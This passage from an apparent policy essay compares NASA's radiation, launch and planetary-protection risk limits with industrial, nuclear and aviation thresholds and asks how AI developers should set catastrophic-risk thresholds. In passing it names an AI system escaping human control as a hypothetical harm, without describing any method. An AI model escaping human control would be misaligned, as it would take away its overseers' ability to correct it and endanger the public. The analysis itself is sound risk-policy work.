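The multiplication by crew size is questionable. Each of the four astronauts has her own 3 percent radiation limit, so the crew bears four cancer risks as well as one shared accident risk. For an individual astronaut, crew size is irrelevant, and the equivalent cancer risk is 2.5 ÷ 270, or 0.9 percent. But the 1 in 270 accident risk applies to a single mission, while the radiation limit applies to a career. An astronaut who flies three times has a total accident risk of about 1.1 percent, equivalent to a cancer risk of 2.8 percent. Depending on these choices, the comparison supports a limit anywhere from 0.9 to 3.7 percent.

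The 1 in 270 is also a design target, and the actual death rate has been higher. Cucinotta and colleagues put astronaut mortality across all NASA programmes at about 1.2 percent, mostly because of accidents in the Apollo and shuttle programmes. Anyone who bases a threshold on the risk tolerated in another activity has to decide whether to use the risk its managers aim for or the rate at which people have died.

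The NCRP and Cucinotta and colleagues disagree about how an astronaut's risk of dying in an accident should affect the radiation limit. In 1989 the NCRP reasoned that astronauts already faced a high risk of accidents, so their radiation risk had to stay small. On that view, a safer rocket leaves more room for radiation. Cucinotta and colleagues use the accident risk as a standard for judging the radiation risk, so a safer rocket makes the old radiation risk look excessive. Cucinotta had already written in 2014 that NASA should take improvements in spaceflight and in ordinary workplaces into account when it sets the limit.

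An AI developer will face the same choice. Suppose it halves the chance that its models help with a cyberattack. If it has a fixed budget for total risk, it may then release a model with a higher biological risk. If it instead treats the improvement as a standard, it has to explain why it has not halved the biological risk too. A developer that uses a fixed budget but wants steady improvement needs a separate rule for it, as NASA has in ALARA.

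### What other space agencies allow

The other agencies that fly astronauts to the International Space Station have studied much the same evidence and chosen different limits. The European, Canadian and Russian agencies allow 1,000 mSv over a career, whatever the astronaut's age or sex, which corresponds to about a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer. Japan's agency sets a 3 percent risk, measured at the mean, and derives dose limits from it, from 500 mSv for a woman in her late twenties to 1,000 mSv for a man over 46. An astronaut with a career dose of 700 mSv would exceed NASA's limit but could still fly for the European agency.

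The agencies' limits differ by less than a factor of two, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the agencies set them independently. The European, Canadian and Russian rules use 1,000 mSv, and international guidance aims to keep the lifetime dose of radiation workers on the ground below roughly the same level. NASA's 3 percent has also relied on ground workers' limits since 2000. If those limits are the wrong reference point for space, all the agencies' limits are wrong.

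### What the same comparisons give for AI

A developer can make each of these comparisons with its own risk. The fullest published attempt is *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, released in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. The engineer used to assess risks at ExxonMobil and wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

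NASA dismissed the option of having no limit because managers, families and taxpayers would object. An AI developer that publishes no risk threshold is operating without a limit, whether or not it means to. If it argued that the risk from its models is negligible, it would have to say what it counts as negligible, and that would be a threshold.

**Deaths in dangerous industries.** Oil and chemical plants sort their hazards by yearly likelihood and severity. The engineer estimates that managers of a well-run American refinery routinely accept, from any single source, at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person. The average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash is about the same.

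A developer who adopts this figure has to convert it from one death to many, which can be done in two obvious ways. One is to hold each individual's risk at 1 in 10,000 a year. An AI system could kill a thousand of the world's eight billion people every year and comply easily, since each person's risk would be only 1 in 8 million. The other is to hold the expected number of deaths constant. The yearly probability would then have to be below 1 in 500,000 for an event that kills 50 people, and below 1 in 10 million for one that kills a thousand.

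For an event that kills everyone, the first method allows a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and the second 1 in 80 trillion. The first figure amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year, and nobody could show that a system meets the second. The comparison is therefore more useful for a disaster on the scale of an industrial accident than for extinction. Even then, someone has to decide whether a company's whole range of models should count as one source of risk, like a storage tank, or as an entire industry. The figure will also go out of date as refineries become safer.

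For AI, the background rate is how often such catastrophes happen without it, the equivalent of ordinary cancer rates. Suppose, for illustration, that an epidemic that kills more than a million people has a 1 percent chance of starting in any year. A developer could promise to add no more than a hundredth of that, or 1 in 10,000 a year. This compares like with like, and historians have at least some records of epidemics. But a version of NASA's objection still applies. A radiation-induced cancer tends to kill earlier than an ordinary one, and an engineered epidemic could similarly be much worse than a typical natural one, so the same number of epidemics could kill many more people.

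On the same assumption, the 1970 approach of doubling the background risk would let a developer add another full percentage point, and the world would have twice as many great epidemics as before. It is hard to imagine anyone defending that in public. The limit also depends entirely on the background rate, so the method allows the most added risk for harms that are already common. A harm that has never happened, such as an AI system escaping human control, has a background rate of zero. Doubling zero allows no added risk, which makes the limit impossible to meet.

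**Limits from regulated fields.** Limits that regulators set in other fields, such as aviation's one in a billion per flight-hour, are the closest match to the ground workers' limits. They are probably the best place for a developer to start, because regulators have had to defend them in public. A developer should borrow the limits that protect bystanders, who have not agreed to the risk. These are generally stricter than limits for employees.

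Both of NASA's objections also apply to AI, however. A developer that takes a number from aviation without aviation's habit of staying well below it will tend to use the whole allowance. The uncertainty is also much greater. An aircraft maker can test a hydraulic pump until it fails and combine thousands of such results, while a developer has no comparable way to calculate the probability that a model contributes to a mass killing. The same number would therefore offer less protection in AI than in aviation.

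The 1 in 270 figure for crew loss, about 0.4 percent per mission, is the most permissive of the published figures for accidents. The MIRI engineer notes that everyone involved in crewed spaceflight knows the danger and considers the work worth it. A developer could use the figure for a hazard that affects only informed volunteers, but few of the AI catastrophes people worry about are limited in that way.

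Comparing what other AI developers allow would correspond to NASA's comparison with other space agencies. When the engineer wrote, they knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards, so there was no figure to copy. Similar figures from several companies would have deserved the same suspicion as the agencies' limits, because companies that train models in similar ways and read the same research are likely to make the same mistakes.

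### Comparisons for human extinction

Accidents in mines, refineries and spacecraft kill a limited number of people at a time. The MIRI engineer takes a precedent for extinction risk from the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared that an atomic explosion might set off fusion in the atmosphere's nitrogen and kill everything on Earth. According to the account the engineer quotes, the physicist Arthur Compton decided before the calculations were done that he would leave the project if the probability was above 3 in 1,000,000. He thought it better to risk a German bomb than to accept a higher chance of extinction.

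The engineer compares Compton's figure with a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. Five percent is nearly 17,000 times Compton's figure. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of ten to a hundred, and that a massive investment in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would cut it by a further factor of ten. Even if the ban cut the risk a hundredfold, both measures together would reduce 5 percent only to 1 in 20,000, about 17 times what Compton would accept.

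The engineer admits several weaknesses in this comparison. The survey figure covers the whole field of AI with no time limit, so the risk from one company's next model in one year would be much lower. The figure also leaves out the benefits of AI that works as intended. Finally, it is the median of experts' guesses, which gives some indication of how worried they are but cannot show whether a particular release is above or below a limit.

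Compton's figure is more useful as a precedent than the survey is as an estimate, because he was considering the right harm. At least one person in charge of a dangerous project was willing to name a probability of killing everyone at which he would stop. But the account doesn't explain how he chose 3 in 1,000,000, so a developer who adopted that number would lack a reason for it from the start. Compton could also apply his threshold only because physicists understood the relevant laws well enough to calculate whether the bomb met it, which nobody can yet do for an advanced AI system.

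### When a number outlives its reasons

An unjustified number can stay in use for decades without anybody behaving badly. The NCRP states in the summary of a later report on radiation safety in low Earth orbit that its career limits rest on a 3 percent lifetime risk, and refers the reader to Report No. 132. NASA adopted the NCRP's figure, and the National Academies committee started from NASA's. Each body could reasonably rely on the one before it, so the figure gained authority each time somebody repeated it, while people lost sight of the comparison with farmers and builders.

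The 1989 argument was that society tolerated a lifetime risk of about 3 percent in ordinary hard jobs. Employers later showed that those jobs could be done at a third of the risk. There is a case for keeping the limit fixed anyway, since NASA plans missions many years ahead and could hardly do so if the limit moved with each year's accident statistics. It would also seem strange to take an astronaut off a flight because coal mines had bought better equipment. But the 1989 argument no longer supported 3 percent, so NASA needed another argument or a lower limit.

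AI developers will feel more of this pressure than NASA did. If a threshold blocks a profitable release, the company will be tempted to look for a comparison that gives a higher number, and it will probably find one, because the comparisons above differ so widely. A capability threshold can also become outdated, as the 400 rem limit did. A company might keep the same test score as its trigger for safeguards after researchers have learned that models with lower scores are dangerous.

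A developer can guard against this by publishing, with the threshold, the comparison it used, the comparison's value at the time, the date, and the size of the change that would reopen the decision. NASA has a trigger of this kind for its 600 mSv dose, which a 30 percent change would lead it to revise. The same trigger, applied to the 3 percent itself, would have forced a review, because the average risk in the four less safe industries fell by about half between 1987 and 2002.

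If the developer later changes its comparison, it should also publish the threshold the old comparison would now give. Under that rule, the NCRP could still have relied on ground workers' limits in 2000, but it would have had to print "about 1 percent" next to the 3 percent and explain why astronauts should accept the higher limit.

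## Allowing for people who have not consented

NASA's advisers compared astronauts with farmers, builders and nuclear workers, who had all chosen their jobs. The public has not chosen the risk from AI, so a developer who starts from 3 percent has to work out how far below it to go. The lack of consent lowers the tolerable risk to each person by a factor of perhaps ten to a thousand. The number of people who could die together makes a larger difference, since it can lower the tolerable probability by a factor of billions.

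### Consent and the freedom to refuse

Suppose NASA planned a flight that would give four residents of a nearby village the same dose of radiation as four astronauts who reach their career limit. Each person would have a 3 percent risk of a fatal cancer. The expected number of deaths in each group, the number of people multiplied by each one's chance of dying, would be 4 × 0.03 = 0.12. NASA accepts that figure for a crew, who could have turned down the flight and can refuse the next one, but nobody would let it impose the same risk on villagers who had not consented.

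An astronaut's consent is imperfect, because her career depends on flying and she has to rely on her employer's estimate of the risk, which may be badly wrong. NASA also applies its limit even to astronauts who would gladly exceed it. According to the National Academies, a flight to Mars would need one waiver for the mission and another for each astronaut. Consent therefore justifies a higher limit, but NASA has never treated it as a reason to have no limit.

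The public's position with AI is closer to the villagers'. A customer who accepts a chatbot's terms of service may agree to some risk to herself, but she can't agree on behalf of her neighbours. If somebody uses the chatbot to start an epidemic, people who have never used a computer will catch the disease too. Unlike the villagers, they can't avoid the risk by moving away.

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, made the best-known attempt to measure how much consent matters. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits, which he estimated from what people spent or earned. For a similar benefit, people accepted roughly a thousand times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as living with electric power. Dividing NASA's 3 percent by a thousand would give the villagers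 a limit of about 1 in 33,000.

A serious flaw in Starr's method is that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't stop it. He also had few activities to compare. When Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly in 1978, they found that voluntary hazards also tend to be familiar and easy to control. Some of Starr's factor of a thousand may therefore come from familiarity and control rather than consent.

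Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses a much smaller factor. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets HSE's limit for workers at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, and its limit for members of the public on whom an industry imposes a risk at 1 in 10,000. Over a 40-year career, the worker's limit adds up to about 4 percent, close to NASA's 3 percent. Dividing NASA's limit by HSE's factor of 10 would give the villagers a limit of about 0.3 percent.

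The true factor is hard to determine because Starr's was based on observed behaviour, while HSE's is a policy judgement. A developer can take ten as a minimum, because a regulator has applied it openly for decades.

### How many people the risk reaches

As the refinery comparison showed, a limit on each person's risk doesn't restrict the total harm. If all 8.3 billion people alive faced a 3 percent risk of death, the expected number of deaths would be about 250 million.

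Safety engineers measure both individual risk, which is one person's yearly chance of dying, and societal risk, which is the chance of an event that kills many people. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West trace the distinction to later work by Starr, who observed that some ways of valuing harm count a year of disability for one person as worse than one day of disability for each of 365 people, although the total is the same.

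HSE has a limit for societal risk too. It regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its likelihood is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Imagine a chemical plant exactly at that limit, with 10,000 people living nearby and an accident that would kill 50 of them at random. Each resident's yearly risk is

1/5,000 × 50/10,000 = 1 in 1,000,000.

HSE considers an individual risk that low to be broadly acceptable. The plant therefore passes the individual test by a factor of a hundred but only just passes the societal one. HSE acknowledges that its individual limits rarely decide a case, because hazards that could breach them usually raise wider concerns first. An AI developer should expect the same with a model that could contribute to a pandemic.

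### When everyone dies at once

Radiation-induced cancers develop in astronauts separately, often decades apart. If each of four crew members has a 3 percent risk of dying from such a cancer and the risks are independent, the chance that all four die from one is 0.03^4, or less than one in a million. If the crew instead faces a 3 percent chance of an accident that destroys the spacecraft and kills everyone aboard, the expected number of deaths is the same, 0.12, but the chance that all four die is 3 percent.

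The contrast is much starker for the whole world. If 8.3 billion people each faced an independent 3 percent risk of death, about 250 million would almost certainly die and about 8 billion would live. If they shared a single 3 percent risk of extinction, there would be a 97 percent chance that nobody died and a 3 percent chance that everybody did. The expected number of deaths is again the same.

Someone who cared only about her own survival would have no reason to prefer either case. One argument for the shared risk is that it treats everyone alike and will probably kill nobody. The argument against it is that extinction would leave no survivors and prevent every later generation from existing, whereas in the other case eight billion survivors could nurse the sick, raise the orphans and make sure that nobody ran the same risk again. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons*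 (1984) that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent of people, because of the later generations that would never exist. Anyone who gives no weight to people not yet born will reject part of his argument, but most people also care whether their country, language or family continues.

Some regulators allow for this by requiring large accidents to be disproportionately rare. For hazardous plants, the Netherlands has used a guideline of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills a hundred. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be a hundred times less likely, whereas keeping expected deaths constant would require it to be only ten times less likely. The Dutch guideline gives an AI developer a precedent for lowering its threshold faster than the death toll rises, although it was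 not designed for events that could kill billions.

### Gains, care and second chances

The National Academies observed that a small group bears the risks of spaceflight while all of society benefits. They concluded that NASA owes its astronauts special protection, including after they leave the agency. In 2017 Congress authorised NASA to monitor and treat former astronauts for conditions linked to their flights. If a former astronaut develops a tumour, monitoring may catch it early enough for treatment to save her life.

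A small group of AI companies decides how much risk to take, and everyone bears it. Billions of people may benefit from better medicine or cheaper goods. But investors and staff receive a much larger share of the gains than a farmer who never uses the product, and the farmer has no more protection than they do. A fair risk limit for the farmer would be lower than one for the staff, even if the hazard were the same.

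Nobody has promised medical care to the victims of an AI catastrophe either. For an incident that injures 50 people, a developer could buy insurance and pay for treatment. In a pandemic, hospitals would fill up and the company would probably go bankrupt. After an extinction, no one would be left to pay or to be compensated. A developer can therefore cite insurance as a reason for a higher threshold only for harms small enough for an insurer to cover.

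Smaller disasters also give society a chance to learn. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, note that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam two years earlier. NASA's limits changed as researchers followed the survivors of the atomic bombings into old age. Waiting for evidence this way is harsh, but it works when the first disaster leaves people able to write better rules. It does not protect against a harm that ends civilisation, so a threshold for that harm has to be right the first time.

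### NASA's limits for people on the ground

NASA already sets separate limits for people who have not agreed to the risks of spaceflight. Its *Armstrong Range Safety Risk Criteria* (2025), a directive for the agency's flight research centre in California, gives the agency-wide limit for a launch as one expected casualty among the public per 10,000 missions. In range safety, casualties include serious injuries as well as deaths. The American standard for objects that fall uncontrolled from orbit is also 1 in 10,000.

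For comparison, NASA's target for losing a crew is 1 in 270 per mission. With four people aboard, that is about 0.015 expected deaths, or roughly 150 times what the agency allows for everyone on the ground combined. Federal rules for commercial launches also limit each member of the public's chance of becoming a casualty to one in a million. An astronaut's risk of dying in an accident is thousands of times higher. The same rules permit ten times the individual risk allowed for the general public for people at neighbouring launch sites, who chose to work near rockets but haven't agreed to that particular launch.

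The number itself was set to match existing practice, which is a weak justification. Until 2010, NASA allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic gas and distant blast waves. The Range Commanders Council, which sets common standards for American test ranges and includes NASA, then merged these into a single limit of 100 in a million, reasoning that commanders already regularly accepted a combined risk of 90 to 100 in a million. The Armstrong centre kept the old limit of 30 for its own flights, most of which involve experimental drones. Debris is the only significant hazard on these flights, so the merged limit would have let the risk from debris more than triple.

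The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from a more principled position on commercial launches. *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions* quotes the FAA's aim that a launch should expose the public to no more than normal background risk, which the agency defined as the risks people voluntarily accept in daily life. If Starr was even roughly right, that is the wrong comparison, because people who accept the risk of driving to work haven't agreed to take an equal risk from somebody else's rocket. In 2016 the FAA also set separate risk budgets for launch and re-entry, so an operator whose vehicle does both can use both budgets. AI developers could likewise gain extra risk budgets by counting training, internal use and public release as separate activities.

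### Nuclear payloads

Some spacecraft carry plutonium for heat and electricity, and an accident at launch could scatter it. The White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019) sets guidelines for the probability that any member of the public receives a given dose. Converted to millisieverts, they are:

| Dose to any member of the public | Highest probability |
|---|---|
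| 0.25 to 50 mSv | 1 in 100 |
| 50 to 250 mSv | 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 250 mSv | 1 in 100,000 |

At roughly 5 percent fatal cancer risk per 1,000 mSv, a person who receives 50 mSv has an added risk of about 0.25 percent. If the probability of the accident is 1 in 100, her overall risk is 1 in 40,000. That is the most the guidelines allow in any of the three bands, and it is 1,200 times lower than an astronaut's 3 percent. The table also pairs likelihoods with severities, as Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI.

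Under the memorandum, the head of the sponsoring agency can approve most government launches. But if the chance of a dose above 250 mSv is one in a million or more, the launch needs the President's authorisation. The director of the White House science office may give this unless the case seems to need the President's own decision. The one-in-a-million threshold is a tenth of the guideline for the same dose, so a mission with a risk of 1 in 300,000 is within the guideline, but its agency can't approve it alone. For these launches, a board drawn from several departments also reviews the safety analysis but does not carry out its own.

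An AI developer could adopt the same structure by setting two probabilities as risk thresholds. If a model's risk were below the lower threshold, the company would decide for itself whether to release it. If the risk were between the two, the company would need approval from someone outside the company who answers to the public. If the risk were above the higher threshold, the company would not release the model.

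### Samples from Mars

NASA's rules for samples from Mars address a hazard that could in principle affect the whole world. Scientists think it unlikely that Martian rock contains living organisms, and less likely still that such organisms could harm life on Earth, but they can't rule out either. NASA's *Implementing Planetary Protection Requirements for Space Flight* (2022) allows a mission to comply by showing that the probability of releasing even one unsterilised particle is below one in a million in each phase. A particle counts if it is at least 10 nanometres across, which is smaller than most viruses.

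But NASA does not require that figure. Clement (2025), in *A case-based approach to backward planetary protection compliance*, explains that engineers on the Mars Sample Return programme doubted whether they could apply a probability with high certainty in every phase, so they planned to use three standards instead. Where analysis was enough, as with stray dust on the spacecraft, they aimed for a chance of release of about 1 in 100 million, leaving a wide margin for error. They would engineer the container to survive extreme landings that had around a one-in-a-million chance of happening. If weight or the environment made either standard impossible, they would use the best available technology.

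The engineers also wanted approval for the return before the spacecraft left Mars orbit. After that, it could only land on Earth on a fixed date or miss the planet and leave the samples circling the Sun, with no time for a formal review. Publishing an AI model's weights is similar, because the developer can't take them back.

In September 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, ordered a revision of the agency's contamination rules. His directive, published in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026), restores a limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission to protect other worlds from microbes carried by spacecraft, but gives no figure for samples brought to Earth. The limit was based on what dry-heat sterilisation could achieve in the 1960s, not on a judgement about acceptable harm. The expert team that NASA assembled that autumn is examining only contamination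 carried to Mars, according to *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* (Cowing, 2026).

The one-in-a-million figure for samples therefore still stands, and NASA may soon need it. According to *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026), the agency began a new effort in November to bring the rover's samples to Earth, after cancelling earlier plans because of their cost.

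The figure limits the chance that a particle is released, not the deaths that might follow. If a released particle were certain to kill everyone, a one-in-a-million chance of release would mean 8,300 expected deaths. To match NASA's launch limit of 0.0001 expected casualties, the chance that a released particle would kill everyone would have to be below about 1 in 80 million. It may well be that low, but no one can calculate it. An AI threshold for the chance of terrorists acquiring a pathogen would also leave the expected deaths unknown.

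### Reactors and airliners

American limits for nuclear reactors are stricter for accidents that reach the public. Behrens and Özcan report that an operator must show that the chance of damage to the reactor core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and that the chance of a large release of radiation is below 1 in a million. The second limit is a hundred times lower because a release contaminates other people's homes, while core damage is mainly a loss to the owner. France's limit for reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one. Britain relies less on fixed numbers and more on a duty, like ALARA, to keep reducing the risk.

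The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also compares the risk from a plant with the ordinary risks of the people around it. Under its safety goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying of cancer. The 1970 committee that advised NASA made the same kind of comparison when it let astronauts double their natural cancer risk. That 100 percent increase is a thousand times what the commission chose for residents, who had not volunteered.

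Airline passengers fall between astronauts and villagers, because they choose to fly but can't inspect the aircraft. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours protects both them and people on the ground.

The limits so far use different units, so the figures below show the pattern better than they show exact ratios.

| Who is at risk | What the limit covers | Limit |
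|---|---|---|
| Astronaut | Fatal radiation-induced cancer | 3% per career |
| Astronaut | Loss of the crew | 1 in 270 per mission |
| British worker | Death at work | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| British public | Death from an industrial hazard | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| American public, combined | Casualties from a NASA launch | 1 expected in 10,000 missions |
| One member of the American public | Casualty from a commercial launch | 1 in 1 million per launch |
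| American public | Large release from a reactor | 1 in 1 million per reactor-year |
| Life on Earth | Release of a particle from Mars | 1 in 1 million per phase (optional) |

All the limits for the public are far below 3 percent, but they don't get much stricter as the possible harm grows. The limit for a particle that might, at worst, threaten all life on Earth is one in a million, the same as the limit for a single bystander at a launch. Institutions have much experience with hazards that kill a few people or a few hundred, but have hardly begun to set consistent limits for hazards to everyone.

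### What physicists offered for particle colliders

The physicist Adrian Kent found the same inconsistency in a debate about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000. Some people had feared that its collisions might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched, and eventually the Earth, into more of itself. Two groups of physicists answered with evidence from astronomy. For example, cosmic rays have struck the Moon in similar collisions for billions of years without destroying it.

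One group concluded that the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 50 million, and commentators found this reassuring. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), Kent multiplied that bound by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and found that it allowed up to 120 expected deaths. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 bystanders. The other group's most cautious bound allowed 60,000 expected deaths.

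Kent then asked what limit would be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards. Even when he assumed a high tolerance for risk and gave no value to future generations, he found that the chance of catastrophe should be no higher than about 1 in 10^15 (a million billion) per year, or 0.000006 expected deaths a year. Counting future lives would make the limit many orders of magnitude lower.

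The physicists fairly replied, as Kent acknowledged, that their bounds were upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it, and that at least one group relied mainly on theoretical reasons to think dangerous strangelets could not form at all. Kent was objecting to treating the bounds as reassuring enough by themselves. His figure is also impractical. The chance that a safety calculation contains a mistake is far greater than 1 in 10^15, so no calculation could show that an activity met the limit, however safe the activity was.

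For AI, Kent's method of multiplying the probability of extinction by the world's population is more useful than his limit of one in 10^15. This simple calculation shows how many expected deaths a small probability implies. Even the 3 in 1,000,000 chance of igniting the atmosphere that Arthur Compton would accept meant about 7,000 expected deaths, given the world's population in the 1940s. But a developer that adopted Kent's limit as its threshold could never show that it had complied, and would in effect have banned itself from releasing anything it thought might cause extinction. Some critics of the industry would welcome that result, but they should openly argue for a ban.

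### The case for imposing some risk

Individual consent can't be the only thing that makes a risk acceptable, because ordinary life would stop if nobody could ever impose a risk without it. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, and a government that builds a power station or licenses a vaccine creates risks for some people who voted against it.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed an alternative in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Hansson holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly qualifies because most people gain from roads, the same traffic laws bind everyone, drivers must carry insurance, and victims can go to court. Voters can also elect a government that will lower the speed limit.

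AI could meet some of these conditions. Its benefits might reach nearly everyone, and a legislature could require insurance and outside inspection. But pedestrians can also drive and impose the same kind of risk on others, while very few people will ever be able to impose a comparable risk on an AI company. National governments also don't represent everyone at risk. American voters can at least remove politicians who permit a dangerous release, but people in Kenya or Peru would bear the same risk of a pandemic without a vote. A government can reasonably accept some risk on behalf of its own citizens, but it has less justification for accepting risk on behalf of everyone else.

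Delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If an advanced AI system could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million deaths, roughly the expected number from a 0.07 percent chance of extinction today. On these assumptions, a one-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point would prevent many more deaths than it caused, but a delay that reduced the risk by only 0.01 percentage points would cause more deaths than it prevented.

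The economist Charles Jones worked out this trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises living standards at a rate g each year but carries a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Another year of AI is worth having as long as the gain in living standards exceeds the risk multiplied by what people would lose:

g > δ × v

Here v is the value people place on a year of life, as a multiple of what they spend in a year. Jones starts it at 6. v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra money. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, society should stop when v reaches 10.

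The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, v takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people are about 55 times richer and have run a 33 percent risk of extinction. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster, v reaches 10 after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would lengthen their lives, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra money does.

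These results show that an intelligent person can defend a risk far above any limit for the public in the table. But the model leaves out most of what makes the public's position different from an astronaut's. In it, one decision-maker chooses for everybody, and everyone gains equally. In reality, someone willing to take a 4 percent risk of death for a richer life has no right to impose it on a neighbour who is not. The model's simplest version also gives no weight to future generations and does not let society pause to make AI safer before continuing.

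In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its economic output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He calculates that spending at least 1 percent of output a year on reducing the risk from AI can be justified even without counting any benefit to future generations. A developer that cites the downsides of delay should therefore also say how much it is spending to make the delay shorter or unnecessary.

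### Who should choose the number

Reasonable people will weigh consent, future generations and the harm caused by delay differently, and no measurement can settle who is right, so it matters who decides. Khlaaf and West, both at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argue that elected representatives and regulators should set the limits through public deliberation. They draw on Starr's view that, in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and then leave the decision to society. They say AI companies do both jobs, deciding how many deaths are tolerable and measuring their own products, while citing competition with China as a reason to hurry.

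Their division of labour would protect against a conflict of interest. A company earns money from a release but would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it will tend to favour a high threshold even if its staff are honest. Behrens and Özcan found that the work is already commonly divided this way in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, where government agencies define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to prove that they meet it.

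Khlaaf and West are less convincing about history. They write that the United States largely established its safety thresholds through broad democratic deliberation. Some spaceflight limits did go through a public process. The FAA sets its limits by published rules, and an elected president signed the guidelines for nuclear payloads. But range commanders based their limit of 100 in a million on the risks they already accepted, and the limit for contaminating other planets was based on the performance of ovens. The National Academies notes that NASA regulates itself on the safety of its own crews. Choosing a threshold democratically is a good standard for AI, but much past practice did not meet it.

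They also associate an emphasis on societal risk with autocratic governments, which care more about the survival of the state than about any one citizen, and they regard extinction from AI as speculative. Their warning is fair when a government uses the national interest to excuse deaths among its own people. But a limit on individual risk alone would permit far too much risk from a hazard that could kill millions at once, as the chemical plant example shows. A democratic body would need limits on both individual and societal risk, and it could adopt them without first settling how likely extinction is.

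Legislators could decide the questions of value, such as whether a pandemic that kills a million people must be more than a million times rarer than an accident that kills one. They are unlikely to debate whether a probability should be one in a million or one in two million, so a regulator could turn their answers into numbers, publish a draft, and respond to objections before the limits took effect. For harms that cross borders, several governments would have to agree on the limits, which will be slower and may fail.

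A developer can't wait for all of this before its next release. In the meantime, it can borrow a limit that a government has already set for bystanders and publish the expected number of deaths it implies. NASA's limit for launches, 0.0001 expected casualties per mission, would allow a probability of 1 in 500,000 for an event that harms 50 people. HSE's limit for a single industrial site would allow a probability of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50. A company that chose the HSE figure would have to explain why people who never agreed to its product should accept a probability a hundred times higher than NASA allows for a rocket launch.

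## Estimating the risk and its uncertainty

Applying a limit requires an estimate of the risk and of how far off that estimate might be. NASA combined the medical records of atomic bomb survivors with animal experiments and physics, and relied on scientists' judgement where data were lacking. For a year on the space station, the top of the estimated risk range is about 19 times the bottom. An AI developer should expect even wider ranges for most catastrophes, but it can copy how NASA split the risk into parts and recorded its doubts about each one.

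### From Hiroshima to the space station

The life-table sum described earlier uses the extra cancer death rate at each age. This simplified example, with invented round numbers for the death rates, shows how the model uses data on bomb survivors to estimate an astronaut's extra rate at age 70.

The calculation starts with the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because researchers know roughly what doses they received and have followed them for decades. Suppose that 4 in every 1,000 unexposed Japanese people die of a solid tumour at 70, and that a dose of 1,000 mSv raised this to 6 in 1,000 among the survivors.

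NASA then has to transfer the increase to Americans, whose ordinary cancer rates are different. Suppose 8 in 1,000 Americans die of a solid tumour at 70. The survivors' rate rose by half, from 4 to 6 in 1,000. Raising the American rate by half would mean 4 extra deaths per 1,000, while adding the survivors' 2 in 1,000 would mean only 2. Multiplying is right if radiation amplifies the cancer risk a person already has, and adding is right if it acts independently of that risk. In their 2009 chapter for NASA, Cucinotta and Durante give the two methods equal weight for solid tumours, which makes 3 extra deaths per 1,000 in this example, and use only the additive method for leukaemia.

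An astronaut's slow exposure probably does less harm than the survivors' single flash, so NASA divides the result by a dose-rate factor. In the 2012 version of the model, this factor is 1.5 for solid tumours, which reduces the 3 extra deaths to 2.

Heavy nuclei need a correction in the other direction, but there are no human data to base it on. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Cucinotta, Kim and colleagues, 2013) cites experiments on mice in which iron nuclei were about 30 times as effective as gamma rays at causing tumours in a gland behind the eye, and more than 50 times as effective in the liver. NASA condenses such results into the quality factor, a formula based on each particle's charge and speed. Cucinotta acknowledges that the central values in the formula rest on "subjective estimates" of what the experiments show.

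Finally, physicists calculate which particles reach each organ after passing through the spacecraft and the body. For a woman who spends a year on the station when cosmic rays are strongest, the dose that counts towards solid tumours is 187 mSv. The steps combine into one formula:

m = r × Q × D ÷ F

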